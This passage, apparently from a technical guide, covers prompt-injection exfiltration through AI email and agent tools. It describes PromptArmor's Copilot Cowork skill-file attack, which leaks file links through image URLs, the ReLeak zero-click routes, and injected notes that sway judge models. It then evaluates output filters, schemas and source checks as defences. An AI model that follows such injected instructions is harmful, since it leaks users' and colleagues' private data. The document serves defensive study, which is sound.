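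In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* identified an exception. Cowork sent a message immediately when the recipient was the user, and users had no setting to change this. The message could contain external images, which Outlook or Teams would fetch when the user opened the message, so even a message to oneself could disclose data.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user uploaded a "skill" (a file of reusable instructions for the agent) that contained an injection. The user then asked Cowork to review the week's work. Cowork found the files involved and obtained a pre-authenticated link for each one, which lets anyone who has the link download the file without signing in. Cowork then put the links inside image addresses on the attacker's site and posted the result to the user in Teams. When the user opened the message, the images loaded, which sent the links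 to the attacker. The Cowork window listed the Teams post among its completed steps but never showed what the post contained.

The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor first ran it with Cowork choosing automatically between two Claude models, then confirmed that it also worked with the stronger one, Claude Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. Five trials is a small sample, and the injection was five lines of an 81-line file that the user had supplied as instructions, which probably made the model more likely to follow it than a paragraph in a stranger's email. PromptArmor says the attack doesn't depend on where the injection comes from, but these trials don't measure how often it would work from an email.

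For anyone designing an output filter, how the data leaked matters more than how often. It leaked through a second output, the Teams message, which a different program displayed under its own rules about images. A filter that checked only the reply in Cowork's own window would have missed the leak, because that reply could have been flawless. A filter therefore has to cover everything the assistant writes, wherever it ends up. This is more pressing for scheduled tasks, because Cowork can run a weekly review with nobody watching.

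PromptArmor presents the problem as a risk of the product's design and lists no fix. It suggests that administrators block file downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, which would make the stolen links useless. This would also make the affected files much less convenient to use, since people could view them only in a browser and couldn't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

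### When the user sends the data

Microsoft's four groups leave out the simplest route, in which the user sends the data herself. If Dana pastes the summary into her reply to the supplier, she sends the attacker her colleagues' addresses. This works with plain text and needs no tools, and the mail server handles the message as an ordinary email from an authorised person. But the attacker can't rely on it, because Dana may not paste the summary or may notice the odd line first.

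The risk grows when an assistant drafts the reply. In Outlook, Copilot can write a draft, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft considers this kind of approval very effective against exfiltration, and it can be if people read what they approve. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid developers by replacing one permission request in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published the figure in support of its own automatic checker, and approving commands is more repetitive than reading one's own emails, so the result may not carry over to Dana, but it is still a reason not to make her attention the only safeguard.

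### The product decisions behind these routes

A developer creates the display routes by choosing to render Markdown. Headings and bold type make a summary easier to read and don't send data anywhere. External images can send data, and a summary of an email about forty chairs doesn't need them. Links are harder to give up because a reader may want to open the page that a summary mentions, which is why Gemini keeps them.

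Giving the assistant access to the whole mailbox lets Dana ask what a supplier promised last month, but it also exposes every colleague's address to an injection in any one message. SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search, exposed emails, calendar entries and files together, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Searching also brings in more untrusted text, because an attacker's email can sit unopened until the assistant retrieves it to answer an unrelated question.

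The third decision is to let one assistant both read and send. An ability that is harmless alone, as the message to oneself was, can still complete a route for data to leave when the developer adds it to the others. For example, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, described three separate ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email, more than a year after the same research team had found a similar flaw called EchoLeak. The user didn't have to open the email, click a link or approve anything, though Copilot did have to process the email while answering a normal request.

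Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three routes by which private data could leave. In the first, Copilot wrote private data into an image address, and Microsoft's Bing search engine fetched the image. In the second, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing such an address, and a background service at Microsoft opened it. In the third, the researchers got past the block on outside connections in the closed environment where Copilot runs program code. The requests in the first two routes came from Microsoft's servers, so a rule that governs only what Dana's browser may load would not have applied to them. Microsoft patched all three vulnerabilities between September and November 2026, and the researchers knew of no customers harmed by attackers this way.

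Users can reverse some of these decisions with Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which OpenAI began offering widely in June 2026. The mode limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI warns that injections can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode only for people at higher risk, because it removes useful functions. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker.

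Dana's task needs very little of this. If her summariser receives only the supplier's email, has no tools and returns plain text, the attack in case B fails because her older messages are out of reach and displaying the summary sends no requests. But the email may itself contain private material, such as a quoted discussion between colleagues, and a shared document can easily combine one person's secrets with another's injection. The text also has to stay plain wherever it is displayed. If Dana's firm posts the summaries to a chat channel, the chat program may turn any web address in them into a link and fetch a preview.

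Even with both details under control, the hidden paragraph can still make this summariser show the attacker's phone number, as in case A.

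## Detecting email addresses, phone numbers and links in a summary

In the July 2025 disclosure about Gemini, Figueroa advised security teams to scan Gemini's output for phone numbers, URLs and urgent security language, and to flag or suppress any matches. Figueroa did not test the idea, but tools for most of the job already existed, because companies use them to find personal data in text before storing or sharing it. One well-known toolkit, Microsoft's *Presidio*, combines patterns, rules and checksums with a model trained to recognise names.

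### From raw text to a list of matches

Suppose the summariser returns Dana's summary in case A, with the extra line "Support contact: 202-555-0199". Before the summary appears on the screen, the filter first decodes it, because a search for @ would miss `&#64;`, which HTML displays as @, and `%40`, which represents @ in a web address. The filter also deletes zero-width characters, which can split a phone number without changing how it looks, and replaces look-alike characters with the ordinary ones they imitate.

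*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured how well this clean-up works for detectors of AI-written text. Deleting zero-width characters restored 97% of the altered documents exactly. For look-alikes, a hand-picked table of 47 pairs worked better than Unicode's full list, which reversed more of the substitutions (98.0% against 61.8%) but made four of the nine detectors misjudge more clean human text. The full list could do worse damage in a summary, because it treats the digit 1 as a look-alike of the letter l and would garble Dana's phone numbers. It is safer to search a cleaned copy, record where each character came from, and make any deletions in the original.

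Next the filter parses links and markup. A link's visible text and destination may not match, so the filter collects both. It also collects image URLs and the contents of `tel:` and `mailto:` links, which start a call or an email when the reader clicks. The filter should use the same parser as the program that displays the summary. Otherwise that program may display a link where the filter found only plain text.

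The filter then searches the summary using regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe the shape of a piece of text. For example, `[0-9]{3}-[0-9]{3}-[0-9]{4}` means three digits, a hyphen, three digits, a hyphen and four digits. It matches 202-555-0199 but not (202) 555-0199, so practical patterns allow more variation. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a pattern for American phone numbers that allows an optional +1, brackets, dots, dashes and spaces. Its email pattern matches some characters followed by an @, a domain and an ending of at least two letters.

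Looser patterns also match more things that aren't contact details. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) gives two sentences containing the same twelve digits, which are part of a payment card number in one and a count of pen strokes in a work of art in the other. For card numbers, Presidio can reduce such mistakes with a checksum, a calculation that most random strings of digits fail. Phone numbers have no checksum, so a filter can mistake a ten-digit order number in a supplier's email for a phone number.

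Named-entity recognition helps with details that have no fixed format. A model uses context to label words that name a person, place or organisation. In "Ask for Mei Tan at the Leeds office", it would label "Mei Tan" as a person and "Leeds" as a location, although no pattern could distinguish them from other capitalised words. Newer models also label contact details. Privacy Filter, a small model from OpenAI that anyone can download, gives every token a label such as "private phone" or "private email" and marks whether the token is at the start, middle or end of the detail. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model labels the whole text in one pass instead of generating a response.

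The patterns and the model will often match the same text, so the filter has to merge their matches. In orders@supplier.example.com, an email pattern matches the whole address and a URL pattern may match the part after the @. Yashwant and colleagues sort matches by start position and then by length, longest first, and skip any that overlap a match already accepted. This avoids double replacements, but if two matches overlap only partly, the end of the skipped one stays visible. A filter meant to remove data should delete everything that either match covers. It should also work from the end of the text to the beginning, so that deletions don't shift the positions of the remaining matches.

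### What to do with a match

Microsoft's *Presidio anonymizer* can replace a value with a label, remove it, mask some of its characters, hash it or encrypt it. These operations change only the value. A summary filter can also change or remove the sentence around an inserted phone number, because that sentence may be as harmful as the number.

| Action | What Dana sees in case A | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
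| Mask the value | "Support contact: [phone number removed]" | The false line remains, along with any claim it makes |
| Delete the sentence or field | No support line | Genuine facts in the same sentence disappear too |
| Make links unclickable | The number as plain text | She can still dial it |
| Warn | The number with a notice beside it | She has to read the notice and act on it |
| Block the summary | A message asking her to open the email | She loses the whole summary |

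If a filter had masked the phone number in the Gemini attack, the reader would still have seen a warning that their password was compromised, and might have searched for a number to call. Deleting the whole sentence containing the number would have removed more of the deception. But if Dana's summary says "Confirm the new date by calling 202-555-0142 by 18 June", deleting the sentence also removes the request and the deadline.

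Blocking a summary gives the strongest protection but is the easiest to abuse. If any phone number can block a summary, ordinary email signatures will routinely do so, and an attacker could include a number deliberately to stop people from getting summaries.

Some filters rewrite the sentence. *CTIGuardian* (2025) describes a model that removes sensitive details from another model's output while keeping the text natural. For example, it changes a request to contact an administrator at a given address into a request to contact the administrator for assistance. The design is meant to keep readers from noticing the removal. That may suit a public chatbot, but it is a disadvantage for Dana, because without a visible gap she wouldn't know to look in the original email for a missing number.

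Yashwant and colleagues use numbered placeholders, a different one for each person, so that people stay distinct and the program can restore the values later. A summariser could use this to give Dana a button that reveals a number the filter removed by mistake. The button would also reveal the attacker's number, so it would need a warning that the number might not be the supplier's.

### How accurate the detectors are

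Evaluations of detectors usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of a detector's matches that are correct, so a filter with low precision removes text it should keep. Recall is the share of the actual email addresses, phone numbers and links that the detector finds. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

On tidy text, pattern matching alone finds nearly all contact details. Yashwant and colleagues tested four designs on 100 invented résumés containing 900 items of personal data. The patterns found every email address and phone number but missed all 100 referees' names, so their overall recall was 88.9%. Three designs that added a name-finding model found all 900 items, though the résumés shared one layout and drew on a small pool of names. Even the slowest design took a median of 38 milliseconds, compared with about nine seconds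 for an LLM call, so speed is little reason to leave out the name-finding model.

For *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) wrote 560 test inputs with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages, and compared the results with those on 100 clean inputs. Presidio's recall fell from 1.000 to 0.952 for email addresses and from 0.800 to 0.763 for phone numbers. Qwen2.5-3B, a small LLM, found every phone number in both sets, but 14 of its responses to the messy inputs were unusable because they weren't valid data. A filter therefore needs a rule for whether to show the summary when it gets no usable answer. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a detection as a success if it had the right type and overlapped the real item at all, so a detector could get credit for a phone number even if it missed the last digits.

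The label a detector gives a match can matter too. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tested Presidio on medical and legal questions that contained invented personal details. Presidio correctly labelled 78% of the phone numbers, but masked 99% of them under some label. A filter that deletes every kind of contact detail can ignore the difference, but one that deletes phone numbers and keeps dates would miss any phone number labelled as a date.

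| Test | Detector and detail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and legal questions (*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information*) | Presidio, email | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same questions | Presidio, phone | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Same questions, medical set | Presidio, URL | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Short sentences with a clue before the value (de Bourcy and colleagues) | Privacy Filter, email | 0.975 | 1.000 |
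| Same kind of sentence | Privacy Filter, phone | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| The value alone, with no clue | Privacy Filter, phone | 0.922 | 0.318 |

Privacy Filter relies heavily on context to detect phone numbers. It found most numbers that followed words such as "my home landline number", but fewer than a third of those that stood alone. Recall was 0.574 when the descriptive words came after the number. In case A, the words "Support contact" come first, which should help. But the attacker chooses the wording, and a misleading description can also cause the model to miss personal details. Its recall was 0.687 when sentences presented such details as something else, for example an email address as the title of a painting.

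Scores over all types of personal data vary much more from test to test. OpenAI reports a token-level F1 score of 0.96 for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a standard synthetic benchmark. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.855 on 2,000 examples from the same benchmark when exact boundaries are required, compared with 0.431 for Presidio. On invented medical questions from another benchmark, SPY, Privacy Filter scored only 0.464, with a precision of 0.324 and a recall of 0.818.

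Part of that drop occurs because SPY counts only details of the person asking the question, as de Bourcy and colleagues point out, so a detector loses precision if it also marks somebody else's. When they trained the model on a tenth of SPY's training examples, its token-level F1 score rose from 0.545 to 0.962. The model could learn this rule because it stayed the same throughout the test, whereas Dana's rule changes with each request.

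Model-based detectors also did better than Presidio in tests across languages. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) compared detectors on hand-labelled text in seven languages. A newly trained model had an F1 score of 88.2, against 69.1 for GLiNER2, another model-based detector, and 61.4 for Presidio. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 languages and 51 types of detail, and found a wider gap, from 0.195 for Presidio to 0.636 for the LLM Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores cover details such as religion and job titles, for which Presidio has few patterns, so they are weak evidence of how well it finds ordinary email addresses.

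Detectors can also mistake ordinary numbers for personal details. In transcripts of maths tutoring, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio had a recall of 0.747 but a precision of 0.254, so about three in four of its matches were wrong. Several LLMs had similar recall and far higher precision. Dana's emails contain fewer numbers than a maths lesson, but their quantities, prices and order references could cause the same errors.

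### What the detectors miss

Contact details can be written in unusual formats that readers still understand. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, Presidio missed phone numbers with extensions and email addresses written with "at" and "dot". Privacy Filter detected some disguised details better than others.

| How the test disguised the detail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Words or brackets in place of @ and dots | 0.561 | 0.976 |
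| Look-alike characters or emoji | 0.824 | 0.907 |
| Line breaks inside the detail | 0.453 | 0.812 |
| Digits written as words | 0.715 | 0.674 |
| Extra or unusual spacing | 0.699 | 0.631 |

Normalisation can undo several of these disguises before the detector runs. Digits written as words are harder to normalise, because "two" and "five" are common in ordinary sentences. A filter could convert long runs of number words into digits and then apply the phone pattern, but it would need a separate rule for every language.

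Each fix can also introduce new mistakes. In *A Few Practical Notes on PII Redaction*, Circo (2026) ran Privacy Filter on the transcript of a customer service call and found that it missed four-digit fragments, such as the end of a social security number. Circo added a pattern that removes any four digits standing alone, which worked on the transcript but would also delete the year from a delivery date. Neither method caught a temporary password that the customer had read aloud as "capital M, lowercase t" and so on. Circo relied on the summarising model to leave it out, which is reasonable unless the transcript contains an injection.

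Detectors also tend to do worse outside English. With a clue before each detail, Privacy Filter's recall was 0.956 in English, 0.758 in Japanese, 0.719 in Arabic and 0.715 in Turkish. For patterns, the country matters more than the language. Yashwant and colleagues wrote their patterns for American formats and note that other regions need different ones. If Dana's firm bought chairs from Italy, an American phone pattern could miss both the supplier's number and an attacker's.

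A text detector can't find anything inside an image, such as the QR code in Permiso's ChatGPT test. The filter would first have to run text recognition on the image or decode the QR code. Presidio includes tools for finding personal data in images, but a filter that receives only the summary's text would have to download the image to use them, and that request could send data to the attacker.

Zafar and Nowaczyk propose combining the results of pattern matching, a name-finding model and an LLM. A contact detail would then get through only if all three missed it, but the combined results would also include the false matches from all three. They haven't measured how well the combination works. Microsoft warns that Presidio can't be guaranteed to find all sensitive information and recommends using other protections too.

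An attacker can't use every disguise in every attack. In case A, the attacker can scramble the phone number only slightly, because Dana has to recognise it and dial it. In case B, the attacker can scramble the data sent out in an image address as much as they like, because nobody at the firm has to read it.

### Dana's summary with every contact detail removed

In case A, the patterns find three contact details in Dana's summary: orders@supplier.example.com in the sender field, 202-555-0142 in the request to confirm the delivery, and the attacker's number, 202-555-0199, in the added line. Deleting all three stops the attack but causes two false removals, the supplier's number and the sender address that Dana asked for. A rule that keeps valid American phone numbers with a plausible description beside them would keep the attacker's number as well as the supplier's.

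A model trained to detect private information, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, might leave an attacker's phone number in the summary. Its phone label covers only numbers associated with a private person, and OpenAI designed it to preserve public information. A number presented as a company's support line looks public, so the model could keep it while working as designed.

The detector works better in Case B. Both lee.home@example.com and mei.home@example.com match the email pattern, and Privacy Filter should recognise them as private addresses. If the injection puts them in an image URL instead, the filter finds the URL when it parses the markup and can delete all of it, including the encoded data, without removing anything Dana asked for. But the same filter would delete her colleagues' addresses even if she had asked for them.

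### Twenty attacks among 30,000 genuine details

Suppose a large email service produces 100,000 summaries a day, of which 20 contain one contact detail inserted by an attacker and 30,000 contain one genuine detail. These figures are invented, but attacks are likely to be rare, and contact details are common in business email.

A detector that removes 95% of all contact details deletes 19 inserted ones and 28,500 genuine ones a day, so only about one deletion in 1,500 stops an attack. If the service shows warnings instead, users see 28,519 a day, nearly all about harmless details, and will soon learn to ignore them.

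Better detection doesn't help, because even a perfect detector would delete all 30,000 genuine details along with the 20 inserted ones, and the proportion of genuine details among the deletions would stay almost exactly the same. A detector can recognize a phone number from its format, but the format doesn't show whether the user asked for the number or who put it there.

The filter would flag fewer summaries if it required Figueroa's third signal, urgent security language, as well as a phone number or link. It could still catch the false password warning in Gemini and Permiso's sign-in notice in Copilot. But it would also flag summaries of genuine security alerts, and it would miss the attacker's line in Dana's summary, which is not urgent.

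Removing all contact details makes sense when nobody needs them. Circo's call summaries were supposed to contain no personal information, so each deletion was correct whether or not an attacker was involved. Filtering email summaries is harder. To catch 19 of the 20 attacks and still be right in half of its deletions, a filter could remove only 19 of the 30,000 genuine details, about one in 1,600. No pattern can be that selective, because the supplier's number and the attacker's have the same form. The filter would also have to use what Dana asked for and where each number appeared in the email.

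## Checking each field against the request and the source

An output schema lists the fields a response may contain and the type of value each may hold. The rule that allows only a sender, summary and deadline in Dana's response is a simple example. It rejects the "Support contact" line whether or not the phone number is genuine.

### A fixed list of fields

Describing a schema in the prompt is the weakest way to apply it, because an injection can specify a different format, as Permiso's did when it made ChatGPT add an "Account" section.

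Constrained decoding is stricter. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) explains that it limits which tokens the model can choose as it writes, so the finished output must fit the schema. Once Dana's summariser has filled in the third field, the only permitted token may be the bracket that closes the response, in which case the model can't start a fourth field even if the injected text calls for one.

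A validator checks the finished response. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) describes one, as part of a defence for AI phishing detectors, that looks for missing fields, wrong types and unexpected fields. It can repair small formatting errors, but it treats serious violations as possible signs of manipulation. Constrained decoding gives no such signal because it prevents the model from generating unexpected fields.

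Many developers write these schemas in JSON Schema, a standard notation that OpenAI and other providers support directly, according to *JSONSchemaBench* (2025). JSON Schema allows extra fields by default, so the developer has to forbid them. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that vendors differ in how strictly they enforce a schema, so a developer should test whether an extra field is rejected.

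Constrained decoding has drawbacks too. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that it slowed two small open models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 and reduced their accuracy, by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. A validator avoids that loss because it doesn't restrict what the model writes, but the application then needs a plan for responses that fail.

A response can match the schema and still be wrong. In a separate test, Verma had models write function calls, which are structured requests to run a tool. Enforcing the schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of validly formatted calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not make their calls more or less accurate.

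Narrower types help with some fields. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* lets a model that reads untrusted text pass only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to a model that takes actions. None of these can hold an injected instruction. In Dana's summariser, `deadline` could accept only a date, and the program could copy `sender` from the email's header without using the model.

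But these types don't guarantee that a value is correct. A date field accepts 28 June as readily as 18 June. A whole-number field would even accept 2025550199, the attacker's phone number without hyphens, unless the developer also limited the range.

The `summary` field has to hold ordinary sentences, so the attacker's number can still reach Dana inside one of them. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a method with a similar limit on the input side. The method extracts data in restricted formats, but needs a second module to clean the text when a task requires the model to read long passages.

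### Tracing each detail to the visible email

To deal with a number inside the summary, the filter can check where the number came from. This source check needs Dana's request, the original email and the finished summary:

1. Work out which text Dana's mail program would show her, and keep the hidden text separately.
2. Extract every phone number, email address and link from the summary, and put them in a standard form so that (202) 555-0142 matches 202-555-0142.
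3. Look for each detail in the visible text, then in the hidden text, then in any other messages the summariser read.
4. Compare it with the verified sender and with contact details the firm already holds.
5. Compare it with what Dana asked for.
6. Keep, label or remove it.

The first step is harder than it sounds because a paragraph can be hidden without white text. Gibney notes that the styling rule `display:none` also works. A filter that recognised only white text would treat a paragraph hidden this way as visible and keep the attacker's number.

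For the fourth step, a verified sender isn't enough, and a phone number that the firm saved before the attack is better evidence. Mail servers can confirm that a message came from the supplier's domain, but the attacker in Dana's case is using the supplier's real account.

In the fifth step, the application should take the request from Dana's own words or from the button she pressed. If it relied on the summarising model to infer what she wanted, the injection could change the result. A request for a summary should cover contact details in the visible text. Dana never mentioned a phone number, but the supplier's request there to call is part of what she wanted summarised. A private address from another message should need a specific request.

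| Detail in the summary | Where the filter finds it | Sender and firm's records | Dana's request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202-555-0142, from the supplier's signature | Visible text | Matches the supplier's record | Covers it | Keep |
| 202-555-0199, the attacker's number | Hidden text only | No match | Doesn't cover it | Remove |
| 202-555-0199, if the attacker writes it openly | Visible text | No match | Covers it | Keep and label |
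| lee.home@example.com | Another email | Matches Lee's record | Doesn't cover it | Remove |
| The same address, after Dana asks for it | Another email | Matches Lee's record | Covers it | Keep |
| 202-555-0124, a copying error by the model | Nowhere | No match | Doesn't cover it | Remove and point to the email |

The third row shows the main weakness of the source check. If an email contains a false number, an accurate summary will repeat it, and a filter that deleted every unfamiliar number would also delete those of new suppliers. But to get through this way, the attacker has to put the number where Dana and any spam filter that reads the message can see it, which makes the attack ordinary phishing again.

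An attacker could also combine visible and hidden text. They could put a phone number in the email's small print, labeled as an order reference, and add a hidden instruction to present it as a support line. The source check would find the number in the visible text and keep it. To catch this, the filter would have to compare how the email and the summary use the number, which requires interpreting what each one means.

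The same check works on links if the whole URL has to match one in the visible email. An injection that adds Lee's address to the end of a link changes the URL, so the match fails even if the address is encoded. Developers could extend the check to amounts and dates to catch the false ones in Gibney's summaries.

The source check is also more likely than a simple detector to avoid false removals. In the invented email service with 20 inserted details and 30,000 genuine ones a day, nearly all the genuine details should appear in the visible text of their emails. The filter would still fail to match some, for example where a number is split across two lines or the model read it from an attachment. If it failed to match one genuine detail in 1,000, it would delete 30 a day. That is far fewer than 28,500, but most deletions would still be wrong, because the filter would remove at most 20 inserted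 details a day.

### Matching each answer to an instruction

A filter can also check which instruction produced each part of a response. In *Robustness via Referencing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed that when models followed an injected instruction, the output sometimes identified it with a phrase such as "For the second instruction". Their defence makes the model identify the instruction every time.

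The software puts the user's instruction on line 1, splits the untrusted text into lines of up to 32 words and gives each line a numbered tag. The prompt instructs the model to find every instruction in the input and, for each one, write the line's tag, repeat the instruction and answer it. The filter keeps the answer tagged as line 1 and deletes the others. If a hidden paragraph in Dana's email contained an instruction to add a false password warning, the warning would have a different tag and the filter would remove it.

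Chen and colleagues tested this on 900 question-answering samples with injected instructions for phishing, advertising and propaganda. Against three small open models, the defence reduced the success rates of five types of attack from between 54% and 97% to at most 4.0%. On a second set of 900 samples, the highest rate with the defence was 7.0%. On the larger GPT-4.1, the defence reduced the range from 28.6–98.3% to 0.4–1.9%.

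The defence had little effect on ordinary work. Accuracy on questions didn't fall, and accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative fell by an average of 1.5 points. The prompt needed two worked examples, because without them some models strayed from the required format and the filter deleted correct answers. Chen and colleagues report no figures for delay, but the model takes extra time to write answers that the filter then discards.

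They also assumed that attackers wouldn't know about the defence. An attacker who knows that the filter keeps line 1 can tell the model to put that tag on the attacker's answer. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues tried choosing a different tag for each request, and attack success stayed below 1%. But they tested this with the same five types of attack, not revised to beat the changing tags. The current tag is always in the model's input, so an attacker might be able to tell the model to use it without knowing what it is.

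A bigger problem for Dana is an injection that changes the answer to her own request. If the hidden paragraph gives the attacker's number as the one for confirming the delivery, the model may use it in the summary and correctly tag the result as line 1, and the filter would then keep the number.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested how readily models follow injections of this kind. They used a language model to write instructions that would leave most of a legitimate answer intact but make it incorrect or harmful. In one of their examples, an otherwise accurate workshop announcement includes the organiser's private phone number, which the user had asked to leave out. For comparison, they used injections with unrelated aims, such as adding an advertisement. Each sample allowed three attempts, and one success was enough. These are the attack success rates for one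 set of summarising tasks:

| Model | Unrelated aim | Incorrect answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 16.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0% | 46.5% | 7.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0% | 39.5% | 12.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, trained to resist injections | 5.5% | 53.5% | 22.0% |

Gong and colleagues didn't test the filter that matches answers to instructions, so these rates don't measure how often it would fail. They show that a model can ignore an obvious change of subject and still repeat a false detail that fits the task. Replacing the supplier's number with the attacker's is most like the attacks in the "incorrect answer" column. The source check would catch that replacement if the attacker's number appeared only in hidden text.

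### A second model as judge

Some defences use another model to make judgements that depend on meaning. The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026) treats a response that does more than the user's task as a sign of injection. *SecInfer* (2025) generates several responses to the same request and has a judge model choose the one that best fits the user's instruction. A judge model could also read Dana's request and the summary, then decide whether each contact detail belongs.

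An attacker can also target the judge. If the judge reads the whole email, the hidden paragraph can contain instructions for it. Giving the judge only the visible text and the summary keeps it from reading the hidden paragraph, but the injection may still make the first model write a message to the judge in the summary.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested a similar attack. LLM judges chose the better of two answers, then chose again after a note addressed to the evaluator was added to the worse one. Every judge was told to ignore claims about grading. The note reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of correct verdicts by the main judges (versions of Claude and GPT-5.6), but 77.3% of those by the small model Qwen3.5-4B. Claude Haiku 5.5 became more accurate with the note, probably because it counted the note against the answer.

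Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return probabilities for fixed questions instead of writing text. The note reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for five of them, but between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. The most vulnerable, Mercury-Decide, was also one of the five most accurate at ordinary judging, so a developer can't infer a judge's resistance to injection from its general accuracy.

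The note was also a fixed attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested an adaptive attack on five judge models, and it succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. Attackers may not need access to the target judge. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes attack text that researchers optimised on the small open model Llama-3-8B, which then worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4, both now old. To reach a judge that checks summaries, such text would first have to pass through the summarising model intact, which probably makes the attack less reliable.

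Dana also has to wait for the judge. Subramanian measured a median of 0.70 seconds per judgment on a laptop for a small decision model, and 117 seconds for a model of the same size that reasoned first. The slower model was 15.7 points more accurate on a hard benchmark, but two minutes is too long to wait for an email summary.

One compromise is to run a fast judge on everything and send only the uncertain cases to a stronger one. On another benchmark, this matched Claude Opus 5.5's 91.7% accuracy while sending it only 17% of the items. A summariser could save more time by first running the source check, which needs no model call, and using a judge only for details the check can't settle.

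Simpler audits of the output are even faster. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests one on a customer-support chatbot with three older models. The audit checks for leaked system instructions, phrases that acknowledge an injected command, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's usual manner. Used alone, it reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 38.6% and added a median of 29.2 milliseconds.

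It also wrongly stopped 6.7% of harmless queries. At that rate, an email service producing 100,000 summaries a day would wrongly stop 6,700 of them. None of the audit's rules checks whether a phone number belongs in the response, so a polite "Support contact" line would probably pass.

### Showing where a detail came from

When a detail passes the source check but doesn't match the firm's records, the application can show Dana where it came from. ChatGPT didn't do this for the links in Permiso's test. If the visible email contains a scam number, Dana's summariser could label the number "From the email; not in your supplier records" and link to the sentence that contains it.

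The application's own code has to add this label, outside the model's text. Otherwise an injection could make the model put "verified" beside the attacker's number. The label should also give a specific result, such as "same number as in your supplier records", instead of calling the number safe, because an attacker writing from the supplier's real account can pass a sender check.

A neutral label on every contact detail would avoid filling Dana's screen with warnings. If the filter removes a number, it can leave a note that the number appeared only in hidden text, without showing the number. These labels help only if Dana reads them and has another way to reach the supplier. If she sees that 202-555-0199 isn't in the firm's records, she can call the number on an old invoice instead.

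## Matching output against a list of private values

In case B the firm already has a list of the strings it wants to protect, such as lee.home@example.com and mei.home@example.com. An exact-match filter searches each response for those strings. It doesn't need access to Dana's request or the supplier's email.

### Building the list and searching the response

A developer can fill the list from the firm's address book, or have the application build a new list for each request from the contact details in the older messages the summariser retrieved. The address book covers every colleague but misses a stranger's number quoted in an old email. The per-request list stays short and includes that number if the model could have copied it. The application can leave out anything that also appears in the visible text of the email being summarised, so that the filter doesn't remove the supplier's own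 details.

When the model returns the summary, the filter converts the summary and the list to the same standard form, then searches the summary for each value on the list. In case B, it finds both addresses in the "Related contacts" line and can mask them, delete the line or block the summary.

The search also has to cover tool calls and image addresses, as the leaks from Notion and Copilot Cowork showed. For this reason, *Silent Egress* (2026) measured leaks in network traffic instead of in the model's visible response.

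Injected instructions cannot make the filter ignore a match. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) detected no leaks past such a filter in 15,000 attacks, but they also used text matching to detect leaks, so they could have missed the same ones the filter did.

Short entries on the list can cause false matches. A full email address rarely appears by accident, but a four-digit phone extension such as 2026 would match the year in a delivery date. The filter can also miss a leak when the model writes only part of a value. If the model writes only "lee.home", a search for the full address finds nothing, and an attacker who knows which email provider Lee uses can fill in the rest.

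Blocking a summary can also reveal private information. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that filtering a model's output can reduce privacy, because it lets an outsider work out almost perfectly whether a particular text was in the training data. Similarly, an attacker could guess Lee's address and have the injection write the guess beside an image from the attacker's server. If a match blocks the whole summary, the image never loads, which hints that the guess was right. Masking only the address avoids that hint, but not loading the image at all would be better.

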